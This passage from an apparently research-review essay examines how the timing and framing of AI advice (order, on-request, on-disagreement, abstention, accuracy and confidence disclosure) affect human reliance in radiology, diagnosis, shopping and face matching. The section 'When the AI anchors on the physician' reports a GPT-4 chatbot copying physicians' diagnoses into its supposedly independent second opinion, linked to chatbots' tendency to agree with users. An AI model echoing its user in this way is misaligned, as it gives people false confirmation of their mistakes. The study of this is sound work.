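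The 60% threshold allows a cleaner test. A finding with 59% confidence and one with 61% are about equally likely to be real, but only the second is flagged with a red triangle. If readers relied only on the image and the confidence figure, the share of findings they reported would rise smoothly through 60%, so a sudden jump there suggests that the flag swayed them. Fogliato and colleagues estimated the jump at 0.24 for AI-first readers and 0.11 for AI-second readers, a clearly significant difference. In the raw figures, AI-first readers reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for AI-second readers.

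The jump in the AI-second group is odd, because these readers answered before any flag appeared. On review they added only 47 flagged findings, about 4% of all those flagged for them, too few to explain the whole jump unless the additions clustered near the threshold. Perhaps the findings just above 60% happened to be easier to see than those just below. In that case some of the 0.11 is unrelated to the flags, and the difference of 0.13 between the groups is the better estimate of how much more a flag influences people when they see it first.

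AI-second readers revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, but on most findings they had agreed with the AI from the start. Where they disagreed, they changed about 5% of their answers. The AI matched the reference answer on 94% of findings and the AI-second readers on 90%, and the two differed on 11%. Because a reader and an AI that disagree on a yes-or-no question cannot both be wrong, these figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements. By this measure, the AI-second readers accepted far too little advice. However, the reference was itself a majority opinion among experts who often disagreed, so some of the readers' apparent errors may not have been errors.

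The AI-first readers accepted more of the AI's advice, both good and bad. The researchers checked this on the findings where they expected experts to agree most, so that the reference answers would be reliable. When the AI was right, AI-first readers were right 96% of the time and AI-second readers 94%. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. These differences are small for groups of 11 and eight people, but like the jump at the threshold, they suggest that seeing the flags first made readers more likely to follow them. Because the AI was usually right, AI-first readers were slightly more accurate overall, at 91% against 90%, but this difference could easily be chance.

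Anchoring almost disappeared on findings that call for immediate care. Readers confirmed 67% of the AI's flags for these findings in the AI-first group and 65% in the AI-second group, compared with 76% and 65% for less urgent findings. Radiologists may look harder when a mistake would be serious. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs to be replicated.

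AI-second readers did not take measurably longer, although reading times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. They still felt that the AI slowed them down, rating its help with speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, against 4.2 in the AI-first group. They called it useful for 17% of images, against 36%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a task they have just finished. When readers reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those in the AI-first group were more inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion (11% of such cases against 6%), which suggests that they took the disagreement more seriously.

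### Physicians and a customised chatbot

Whereas the X-ray system gave a number and a flag, a chatbot can write out a diagnosis, with arguments for it and criticisms of the physician's own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

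The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4 with a long set of standing instructions. AI-first physicians pasted in the case and saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. AI-second physicians wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted them in together with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently. It then compared its answers with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis. AI-first physicians could also ask for this comparison.

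AI-first physicians scored 85% on average. AI-second physicians averaged 75% on their first answers, using only ordinary resources, and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Those first answers are the only baseline, as there was no separate group without AI. Some of the AI-second group's improvement could come from looking at the case a second time.

The three-point difference between the orders was not significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. Their data are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for AI-second to an eight-point advantage for AI-first. AI-first physicians scored nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's treatment, and this difference was significant. The two groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The nine-point difference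 comes from one of several secondary comparisons, and Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

The gap between the physicians and the AI depends on which of two scores is used for the AI working alone. The published paper and its preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), both give 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The discussion mentions a median of 89.5%, so the 90% is probably a rounded median, which the abstract compares with averages. If so, 87% is the fair comparison, and the AI-first physicians scored only two points below the AI.

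These physicians were much more willing to revise their answers than the radiologists. After seeing the AI's analysis, the AI-second group improved its final diagnosis or next steps in 52 of 146 cases and made them worse in 12. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. The physicians had a written critique to read and had to state whether they were keeping or changing each answer. They could also add an idea to a list without admitting that the rest was wrong, whereas a radiologist who changes "absent" to "present" has to reverse a decision.

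In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve physicians' scores, even though the chatbot did very well alone. Everett and colleagues credit their structured design for the better result in their own trial. The design may well have helped, but the physicians in the earlier trial were also much less experienced with such tools. In that trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

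### When the AI anchors on the physician

People ask for a second opinion because someone who has not heard the first may notice what it missed. The physicians in the AI-second group did not get a fully independent second opinion. The AI was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but it received those answers in the same message as the instructions, and a researcher running the sessions noticed that the AI's lists looked suspiciously like the physicians'.

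The researchers then compared 29 cases from each group. The AI produced its lists in the AI-first group without being given any physician's answer, so those lists showed how much agreement to expect by coincidence. They included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases, compared with 48% in the AI-second group, where the AI had been given the answers. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The sample covers only two of the six cases, and another language model determined which items matched, but the difference between 3% and 48% is too large for these limitations to explain.

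This anchoring makes the advice less useful in two ways. The AI listed five diagnoses, so when three of them were the physician's own, it could add only two that the physician had not thought of. Agreement also stopped being good evidence that a diagnosis was correct. A physician who finds their diagnosis on an independent list has some reason to be more confident in it, but a list that partly copies their answer can make them more confident in a mistake. Everett and colleagues connect the problem with chatbots' general tendency to agree with their users.

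It also complicates the comparison between the two orders, because the AI-second physicians received different advice as well as later advice, and nobody scored that advice separately. The AI-first group may have made better final decisions because it was more open to the AI's ideas, or because those ideas were better. The X-ray study does not have this problem, since the AI worked from the image alone.

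As a fairly simple remedy, the software can send the model the case without the physician's answer, save the result, and only then send the answer for comparison. The trial suggests that asking the model to ignore what it has already read is not enough.

### Summaries above or below the reviews

Amazon shows shoppers an AI-written summary of customer reviews before the reviews themselves. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how much this order matters. They showed 278 people the descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked how they felt about each and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Half the participants then saw an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. Everyone rated the product again after each step. The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative,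 so they sometimes contradicted each other.

A summary shown before the reviews shifted people's attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with only about 0.4 points when it was shown after them. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews than towards the summary.

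The summary lost influence when people read it second, but the reviews did not. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that people anchor on whichever source comes first. People who have just read what customers wrote may see little reason to change their minds over a summary of it, whereas people who have read only the summary have good reason to take the reviews seriously. This is partly sensible, although Amazon's summaries draw on many more reviews than the four participants saw.

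People did not seem fully aware of how much the summary influenced them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Helpfulness and influence are not quite the same, though, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. If this finding holds up, warning people to distrust AI would do little to reduce the summary's influence, because these people already said they preferred the reviews.

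The experiment cannot show which order leads to better purchases. The researchers made the positive and negative summaries by reversing the wording of real ones, so there was no correct opinion of the camera. They also made sure that everyone read both the summary and the reviews, whereas a shopper who stops at the summary won't see the reviews that might correct it.

### What patients make of the order

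Patients have to decide whether to trust a doctor who has seen AI output that they have not. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the first of two experiments, 489 participants trusted the doctor's decision less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features of the image. In their comments, many worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and some proposed that the doctor decide first.

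The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. Average trust in the decision was 4.87 on a seven-point scale when the doctor looked at the AI's diagnosis together with the images, and 5.35 when the doctor made an assessment first. Without any AI, it was 5.17. When the AI only highlighted features, trust was about 5.5 in either order. People's willingness to follow the doctor's advice varied less, and it did not differ significantly between the two orders when the AI gave a diagnosis.

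In the AI-second stories, the doctor also told the patient the first assessment before turning to the AI. The gain in trust may therefore depend on patients seeing that the doctor formed an opinion independently, which a hospital could easily fail to convey. The participants were about 25 years old on average and mostly part-time students, and they were imagining conditions such as glaucoma that mainly affect older people. Their answers also don't show which order produces better diagnoses. Their preferences do conflict with those of the radiologists, who found the AI less useful in the order that reassured the participants.

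### When each order pays

Order matters only where the person and the AI would disagree. Suppose that seeing the advice first makes people likelier to end up with the AI's answer. Let x be the increase in that probability when only the AI is right, and y the increase when only the person is right. On yes-or-no questions:

Gain from AI-first = x × (cases where only the AI is right) − y × (cases where only the person is right)

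If people favour whichever answer comes first, regardless of its quality, x and y are equal. AI-first then gives better results exactly when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the difference in their accuracy comes only from cases where one is right and the other is wrong. But if answering first also helps people to recognise bad advice, y is larger than x, and AI-second can give better results even when the AI is somewhat more accurate. In the worked example from the first section, only the AI was right in 32 cases and only the person in 12, so y would have to be more than two and a half times x for AI-second to give better results.

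The experiments that report scores for both orders fit this reasoning fairly well. The table also includes the alien study by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people and the AI performed about equally well.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | AI-first | AI-second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of dogs | about 90% | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Written medical cases | 75% | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| Alien patients | 80% | 79% | no better than alone | 89% |

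Three studies with different tasks and participants cannot establish a rule, and the alien study was a small pilot. The closest to a direct test is *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, which varied the timing and quality of the advice given to teams making predictions. Early advice improved the teams' decisions because they adopted it more readily, but it made their decisions worse when the algorithm was poor. Teams that got advice early also put less effort into working out together what drove the outcomes, and the harm from this may not show until they face a problem the algorithm handles badly.

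Clinical evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 studies and found that clinicians gained more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from judging first. This would be expected if the AI was usually more accurate than the clinicians, but studies that use different orders also tend to differ in other ways.

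Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found the opposite in an experiment with physicians who thought aloud as they made their diagnoses. Those who saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least accurate. The physicians who saw the advice second examined the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, were better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. In the formula's terms, y was larger than x. This is the best evidence that answering first can improve physicians' judgment of advice as well as reduce its influence. Thinking aloud may have helped, since it makes it harder to glance at the AI's reasons and move on, as many of the radiologists seem to have done.

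On present evidence, showing the AI's opinion first is better when the AI is clearly more accurate than its users on that kind of case and they tend to give it too little weight. Radiologists reading chest X-rays may be an example. According to a meeting report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI outperformed 78% of the 227 radiologists in one study, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its answers too little weight. Having people form their own opinion first is better when they are about as accurate as the AI, or when nobody knows how well the AI will do on new cases. It also makes sense when following a wrong suggestion would do much more harm than missing a right one, a difference the formula ignores.

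The best order is hardest to choose for beginners. They are less accurate on their own, which favours showing them the AI's opinion first, and Liu and colleagues found that junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones. But beginners are also the most easily misled when the AI is wrong, as Dratsch and colleagues found in their mammogram experiment. No group in that experiment answered before seeing the AI's opinion, so we can't tell how much doing so would have reduced the harm.

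A hospital can find out which situation it is in by having its staff and the AI diagnose the same past cases separately, then counting how often each was right when they disagreed. With a chatbot, this count is informative only if the model never saw the staff's answers.

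## Showing advice only on request or on disagreement

In the experiments on order, everyone eventually saw the AI's advice on every case. An interface can instead show the advice only when the person asks for it, or only when it differs from their answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas in three preregistered experiments.

The task resembled a passport check. Members of the public in Germany saw pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed the same man. Half of them did. A real face-recognition model classified each pair as a match or a mismatch. It was right 92.5% of the time, so each block of 40 pairs contained three wrong predictions. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not how often. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), by the same research group,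 had varied this error rate.

### Advice on request

In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half the pairs, the AI's prediction appeared beside the photographs. For the other half, it stayed hidden unless the person pressed a key, which people did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

Two opposite effects produced this result. When people asked for the advice, they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. Their odds of answering correctly were about 1.5 times as high as with concurrent advice if the AI was right, but no higher if it was wrong. When people did not ask, they avoided the AI's errors but also missed its corrections. Their odds of answering correctly were about twice as high as with concurrent advice if the AI was wrong, but only 0.7 times as high if it was right.

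Asking for advice may not itself make people more compliant. They probably asked when they were unsure, and an unsure person has good reason to follow an AI that is right nine times in ten. They might have followed the same advice just as readily if it had appeared unasked. The average for concurrent advice also includes the pairs where people felt certain and ignored the AI. Only a comparison of the two whole conditions is a fair test, and that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

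A weakness of giving advice only on request is that people must notice they need help. Many of the mistakes in the on-request condition were on pairs where the AI had the right answer but nobody asked for it.

People who know little about a subject may ask for advice almost every time. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers had picked questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people who could request the chatbot's answer did so for about five of the six questions. They declined to answer 2% of the time, compared with 32% for people without AI, and their rate of correct answers was 11%, compared with 28%.

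In a separate experiment, the chatbot's answers appeared automatically, and the share of "I don't know" responses was 1% instead of 35%. Requiring people to ask for advice had therefore offered little protection. Financial incentives helped a little. When people earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they requested advice on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and their rate of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%.

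The film questions are a deliberately bad case for this design, but they help explain the low request rate for faces. People judging faces could see the evidence and were usually right without help. Having to press a button deters people from taking advice when they already have an answer they are happy with, so it limits reliance least among those who know least. The meal experiment doesn't show how well this design works on its own, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the on-request arm with their other forcing designs.

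### A similarity score on request

The second experiment combined timing with supporting information. All 77 participants saw the AI's match or mismatch prediction for every pair of faces. For half the pairs, they also saw a score for how similar the two faces were, and for the other half, they could press a key to see it. This score counts as context information, like a confidence score. The researchers explained that the AI classified any pair above 60% as a match, so a score of 62% indicated a close call and 95% a clear match.

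Earlier face-matching studies had displayed such scores on every pair, but this did not reduce over-reliance. Kokje and colleagues hoped the scores would be more useful if people saw them only on request. However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. People asked for the score on 12.6% of pairs, and when they did, they agreed with the AI less often than usual. This made them less accurate when the AI was right. They were slightly more accurate when it was wrong, but there were too few such cases to rule out chance.

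Kokje and colleagues infer that people request advice when they are undecided, but request a score when they doubt advice they can already see. People requested the score on 19.9% of the AI's wrong predictions and 12.0% of its right ones, so their doubts had some basis. But wrong predictions were so rare that the AI was still right in about 88% of the cases where people requested it. They should have accepted the advice in most of these cases, but seeing the score did not lead them to. It is impossible to tell whether the score deepened their doubts or merely failed to remove them, because only people who chose to look saw it.

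The paper goes further and calls the scores detrimental, because people did better with the first experiment's plain advice than with the second's scores, especially when they had asked for the advice. This seems too strong, since the two experiments had different participants, and the requests came from undecided people in one and doubters in the other.

Explanations shown on request may affect reliance differently from a similarity score shown on request. In a 2024 object-classification experiment by Papenkordt, which Kokje and colleagues cite, people who asked for explanations relied on the AI more, which reduced under-reliance but left over-reliance unchanged. Those explanations included written descriptions of features, whereas a similarity score gives someone who doubts the AI nothing to check against the photographs.

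### Advice on disagreement

In the third experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with concurrent advice and 40 with advice only on disagreement. In the last condition, they answered first. If the AI's prediction contradicted their answer, they saw the prediction and answered again. Otherwise, they moved on to the next pair. The researchers explained this rule in advance and warned that a contradiction did not necessarily mean the person was wrong.

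People were more accurate with either kind of advice than without AI. They scored 93.2% with advice shown only on disagreement and about 92.3% with concurrent advice, but the difference was not significant. The 93.2% was the only average in the three experiments to exceed the AI's 92.5%.

The first answers make it possible to trace where the 93.2% came from. The table converts the published percentages into cases per 1,000 decisions.

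| First answer and AI's prediction | Cases | Does advice appear? | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 827 | No | 827 |
| Only the AI right | 98 | Yes | 58 |
| Only the person right | 56 | Yes | 47 |
| Both wrong | 19 | No | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 932 |

People were right in about 88% of cases before they saw any advice. When the AI contradicted them, they switched to its answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative AI reliance was 0.59 and relative self-reliance was 0.84. They distinguished right advice from wrong much better than people without explanations in the hotel-review study, who followed both about equally often. Perhaps looking again at two photographs settles a doubt more easily than rereading a review.

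After each disagreement, people also rated their confidence in their final answer. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they rejected right advice, so a rejection made with low confidence was more likely to be a mistake. But people who correctly accepted the AI's advice were no more confident than those who made a mistake. Kokje and colleagues take this as a sign of scepticism towards advice that contradicts a judgment already made. They did not collect these ratings for concurrent advice, so they could not check whether people are less sceptical of it.

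### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

Showing advice only on disagreement doesn't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake, as the last row of cases in the table shows. Suppose both wrongly judge that photographs of two different men show the same person. Because there are only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, so no advice appears and nothing prompts the person to look again. The person may even become more confident, since they know that no advice means the AI agrees.

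The person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer in 1.9% of all decisions, or about a quarter of those where the AI was wrong. Even someone who resolved every disagreement correctly could therefore not have scored above 98.1%.

The main result on over-reliance also depends on how shared errors are counted. Kokje and colleagues report that people accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of decisions with advice on disagreement, compared with 2.1% with concurrent advice. The 0.9% figure leaves out shared errors, because no advice appeared in those cases. The 2.1% figure includes them, because people with concurrent advice gave no first answer that could be used to separate them out. With shared errors included in both conditions, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.8% of decisions with advice on disagreement and 2.1% with concurrent advice. Where the AI was wrong, people were significantly less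 accurate with advice on disagreement than with concurrent advice.

The researchers acknowledge this, but add that showing advice only on disagreement performs better once they exclude the shared errors. That comparison is unfair because it removes people's own mistakes from one condition and leaves them in the other.

On yes-or-no questions, this design cannot correct anyone when the AI is wrong, because the advice then appears only to people who have answered correctly. It can only mislead some of them, as it did in nine of the 56 cases in the table. Its benefit has to come from cases where the AI is right. With this design, people rejected correct advice in 4.0% of all decisions, compared with 5.6% for concurrent advice. The design was intended to reduce over-reliance, but it seems to have helped by reducing under-reliance. The paper's general conclusion that holding advice back reduces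 over-reliance but increases under-reliance does not fit this experiment well.

People and AI systems share errors elsewhere too, partly because some cases are hard for both. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, analysed data from 109 physicians who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas, first alone and later with an AI that explained its answers. Physicians working alone had made the same mistake as the AI in 150 (51%) of the 296 cases where it was wrong, compared with an error rate of 30% in cases where it was right.

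Even when there are many possible answers, a person and an AI may make the same mistake surprisingly often, and then no disagreement would trigger the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI produced possible diagnoses during every consultation but displayed them in only about half. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could not see its suggestions still put the same wrong diagnosis first in an estimated 39% of cases, compared with 56% for doctors who could see them, although the difference was not statistically significant.

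That AI had access only to what came up in the conversation, so if a doctor didn't ask about a symptom, both lacked the information. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the tool, but this finding does not favor the company.

Showing the AI's agreement would probably not solve the problem. In the melanoma data, physicians saw the AI's answer whether or not it matched theirs. They corrected 19 of the 150 errors they shared with the AI, but also abandoned 58 of the 853 correct diagnoses they shared with it. At least two weeks passed between the two readings, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. To catch shared errors, a designer needs a check that doesn't depend on disagreement. This could be a second human reader, or a request for a second look whenever the AI's score is close to the 60% cut-off, even if the person agrees with it. Kokje and colleagues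 tested neither.

Their results for wrong advice come from little data. With three wrong predictions per block, the third experiment had 258 decisions with wrong advice in each condition, from only nine different pairs of faces, so a few unusually deceptive pairs could have had a large effect. The experiment had no condition in which people answered first and then always saw the advice, so it cannot separate the effect of answering first from that of hiding the AI's agreement. Half the pairs were mismatches, whereas nearly all travellers at a real border carry their own passport. Officers who rarely meet an impostor may respond differently to a warning.

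### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Developers are also building AI systems that abstain from giving advice when it is likely to be wrong, which should make the remaining advice more reliable. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked whether abstaining also changes how people treat the advice they do get.

In their experiment, 455 Americans made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each decision had four or five options, two of them equally good. People chose an option, read the AI's message, and then confirmed or changed their choice. One group saw only "No advice available" on two of the third to sixth decisions, picked at random. The other group always got advice. On two of those four decisions, the AI recommended a good option other than the person's own,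 even if the person had already chosen well. In both groups, the AI recommended switching to a good option on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how many people accepted.

The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. The table separates the 115 who rated themselves highest, the "self-rated experts", from the other 340.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
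|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts: accepted advice on last two decisions | 38% | 53% |
| Others: accepted advice on last two decisions | 73% | 68% |
| Self-rated experts: final answer right, decisions 3–6 | 85% | 82% |
| Others: final answer right, decisions 3–6 | 93% | 84% |
| Self-rated experts: final answer right, last two decisions | 78% | 87% |
| Others: final answer right, last two decisions | 90% | 85% |

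Abstention had a significantly more positive effect on acceptance among self-rated experts than among the others. Acceptance declined among the others, but that could be chance. Abstention seems to have kept the experts from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Experts in the abstention group accepted it 61% of the time before the first abstention and 67% afterwards. People's actual accuracy at the start did not predict how they responded, so their response apparently depended on how good they thought they were.

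Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgment. When the AI sometimes abstained, self-rated experts rated its burden at 2.1 on a five-point scale instead of 2.6, while the others reported no difference. But by the paper's estimate, the lighter burden accounts for only about two percentage points of the 15-point rise in the experts' acceptance.

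Irritation may be part of the explanation. During the first six decisions, the AI contradicted people about three times if it always advised and once if it sometimes abstained, and some of the extra contradictions were of good answers. The researchers found no sign that experts who were contradicted more often accepted less advice later. But the group that always got advice had only 55 experts, so the check could easily have missed an effect.

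The AI's advice was always right, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance. With an AI that makes mistakes, the same rise in acceptance could lead confident users to accept more wrong advice. Random abstention also lowered some participants' accuracy by withholding good advice. Across the last six decisions, self-rated experts did about equally well in both groups, but other participants were right about eight percentage points less often when the AI sometimes abstained. A system that abstained mainly when it was likely to be wrong would reduce accuracy less.

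As part of the treatment, the researchers also told the abstention group that the AI advised only when its input would be highly valuable, and that any recommendation reflected high confidence. Before the first abstention, self-rated experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates, which suggests that the description alone had little effect, although the numbers were small. People might respond less well to a system that went silent without explanation.

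## Telling users how accurate the AI is and where it fails

An AI that abstains decides for the user when its advice is worth having. A designer can instead show all the advice, state how reliable it is, and let the user decide. This context information should correct Pm, the user's estimate of the probability that the AI is right. It ranges from one accuracy figure for the whole system to a confidence score for the case on the screen.

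### One accuracy figure for the whole system

Someone who reads that an AI is right 95% of the time can compare this with their own accuracy and decide whether to follow the AI by default. The figure can raise or lower their overall reliance, but it doesn't show which cases the AI gets wrong.

Kokje and colleagues isolated this effect in another of their face-matching studies. Ninety-four students judged 192 pairs of photographs in four blocks, one without AI and three with AI predictions. In each AI block, the screen gave the system's accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. Participants thought they were using three different algorithms, but all the predictions came from one model that was right about 93% of the time.

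The 70% label made people follow the AI's advice less often than the 95% label did, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the prediction was right, their odds of answering correctly (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 0.83 times as high with the 70% label as with the 95% label. When the prediction was wrong, their odds were about 1.4 times as high. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the labels.

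Surprisingly, with the "unknown" label, people did as well as with the 95% label when the AI was right, and their odds of answering correctly were about 1.5 times as high when it was wrong. Forty of the 94 people were more accurate than the AI in this block, compared with 30 in the 95% block. The 95% label was nearly accurate, but it seems to have made people less watchful without any benefit. However, each block contained only three or four wrong predictions.

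In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared telling people an AI's overall accuracy with giving them more specific information. They asked 272 Americans to judge from a short table of facts, such as age, education and working hours, whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and it was right 80% of the time. One group saw only its prediction. Another also read beforehand that it was right 80% of the time, a third saw its confidence in each prediction, and a fourth saw how accurate it was for similar people. A fifth group, recruited separately, had no AI.

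Everyone made 10 practice decisions and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40. The researchers chose these eight so that the AI's confidence was below 80% in four, which was a useful warning, and above 80% in the other four, which was misleading.

The table compares each group's odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only the prediction. A value of 1 means no difference. Each column covers the same cases for every group, including groups that didn't see a score.

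| Information added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong, low confidence | AI wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence score | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure raised the odds that people relied on the AI by about a third, whether the AI was right or wrong. The two increases for wrong advice could be due to chance, since there were few such cases, but they are as large as the increase for right advice. Again, people relied more on the AI without getting better at judging when they should.

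This hardly affected their scores. People without AI were right 78.0% of the time, those who saw only the AI's prediction 79.0%, and those who also saw its overall accuracy 79.6%. Always following the AI would have scored 80%. Following it more often, but equally often whether it was right or wrong, could therefore raise scores only from 78% to 80%. The possible gain would be larger with an AI much better than its users.

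An overall accuracy figure also depends on the data the developers used to measure it. The random forest was right on 90% of the records it had learned from but only 80% of new ones, and the 80% was itself measured on Californian survey data for 2018. Such gaps can be more serious in medicine. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which skin-cancer classifiers matched or outperformed non-specialist clinicians on curated test images, but their performance varied widely between datasets and settings. A clinic whose patients or cameras differ from those in the test can't assume the published figure applies.

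### Areas where the AI is weak

Breaking down the AI's accuracy by type of case lets people follow it on some types and not on others, provided they can recognise which type they are dealing with. Some training programmes turn such breakdowns into rules about when to rely on the AI. The simplest approach is to state the accuracy for each type.

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi's *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that people made little use of accuracy figures. The researchers asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to say which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Some of the AI's recommendations came with short videos about the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on that kind of image, and its output for the question. The stated accuracy ranged from 72% to 93% depending on the kind of image, but it was unrelated to how often people followed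 the recommendations. Requiring people to watch the videos raised agreement with the AI by about four percentage points for animals, which could be due to chance, and by eight for crowds, but it did not make people better at rejecting wrong recommendations.

The study's design explains part of this over-reliance. The accuracy figures were real, but the researchers picked the questions so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants got no feedback, so they could not tell that the figures did not apply to the images they saw. Users face much the same problem when their cases gradually become harder than the ones the AI was tested on.

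Behzad and colleagues displayed this information for each case. They trained a second, simpler model to predict where the AI would go wrong. This model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the display showed how often the AI had been right for the person's group, for example 82.5%. When tested on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the second model could tell them apart only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers often don't know precisely where their system is weak.

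As the table shows, participants given this figure followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice that came with a low figure, but they also followed more of the wrong advice that came with a high one. They scored 81.5%, a point lower than the group given a confidence score. Behzad and colleagues suggest that the figure calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence score, but the differences were not significant. The researchers had also chosen cases in which the figure and the confidence score fell on the same side of 80%, so the two had little chance to produce different results.

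Disclosing a limitation once, before people start, is more common in practice, and it is what Ventura and colleagues tested. They introduced 418 people in the UK to an AI that rated photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma. Each output included a melanoma score, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. All participants got a general description of the system and its accuracy. What differed was the rest of the onboarding:

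- One group saw no example outputs.
- Three groups saw two examples, which were both confident, both unconfident, or one of each.
- The disclosure group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the output a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

Participants then looked at 15 cases and rated how far they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. They did not diagnose anything themselves, so the experiment measured trust and not reliance. The three ratings were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so people seem to have treated the trust ratings as estimates of Pm. This makes the trust ratings more useful than they usually are.

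Average trust was 73% in the disclosure group and 67% in the group without examples, and estimated accuracy was also about six points higher in the disclosure group. These groups differed in the examples as well as the disclosure, so the gap does not show that learning about a weakness made people trust the AI more. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the warning about altered photographs. Its average trust was about 71%, and the two-point difference could easily be chance. The disclosure itself therefore had no detectable effect on trust, although a check suggested that participants had taken it in. The examples may account for most of the increase in trust. As with the videos about animals and crowds, people may take additional information about an AI as a reason to trust it, whatever the information is.

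Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more for calibration than what they learned in the onboarding beforehand. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the model's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that person saw. Each person saw one of five sets of cases. For the trust ratings, the set explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the onboarding only about 3%. However, the set explained only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. Much of the 31% probably arises because the model did better on some sets than on others, which would make the distance differ between sets even if everyone rated every prediction 70%. Participants also never learned the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from, and the researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

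### Confidence in the case at hand

A confidence score comes closest to giving users what they need to apply the rule for relying on advice. If an AI's scores are well calibrated, it is right in 62% of the cases where it reports 62% confidence, so a user who is more than 62% confident in their own answer should keep it.

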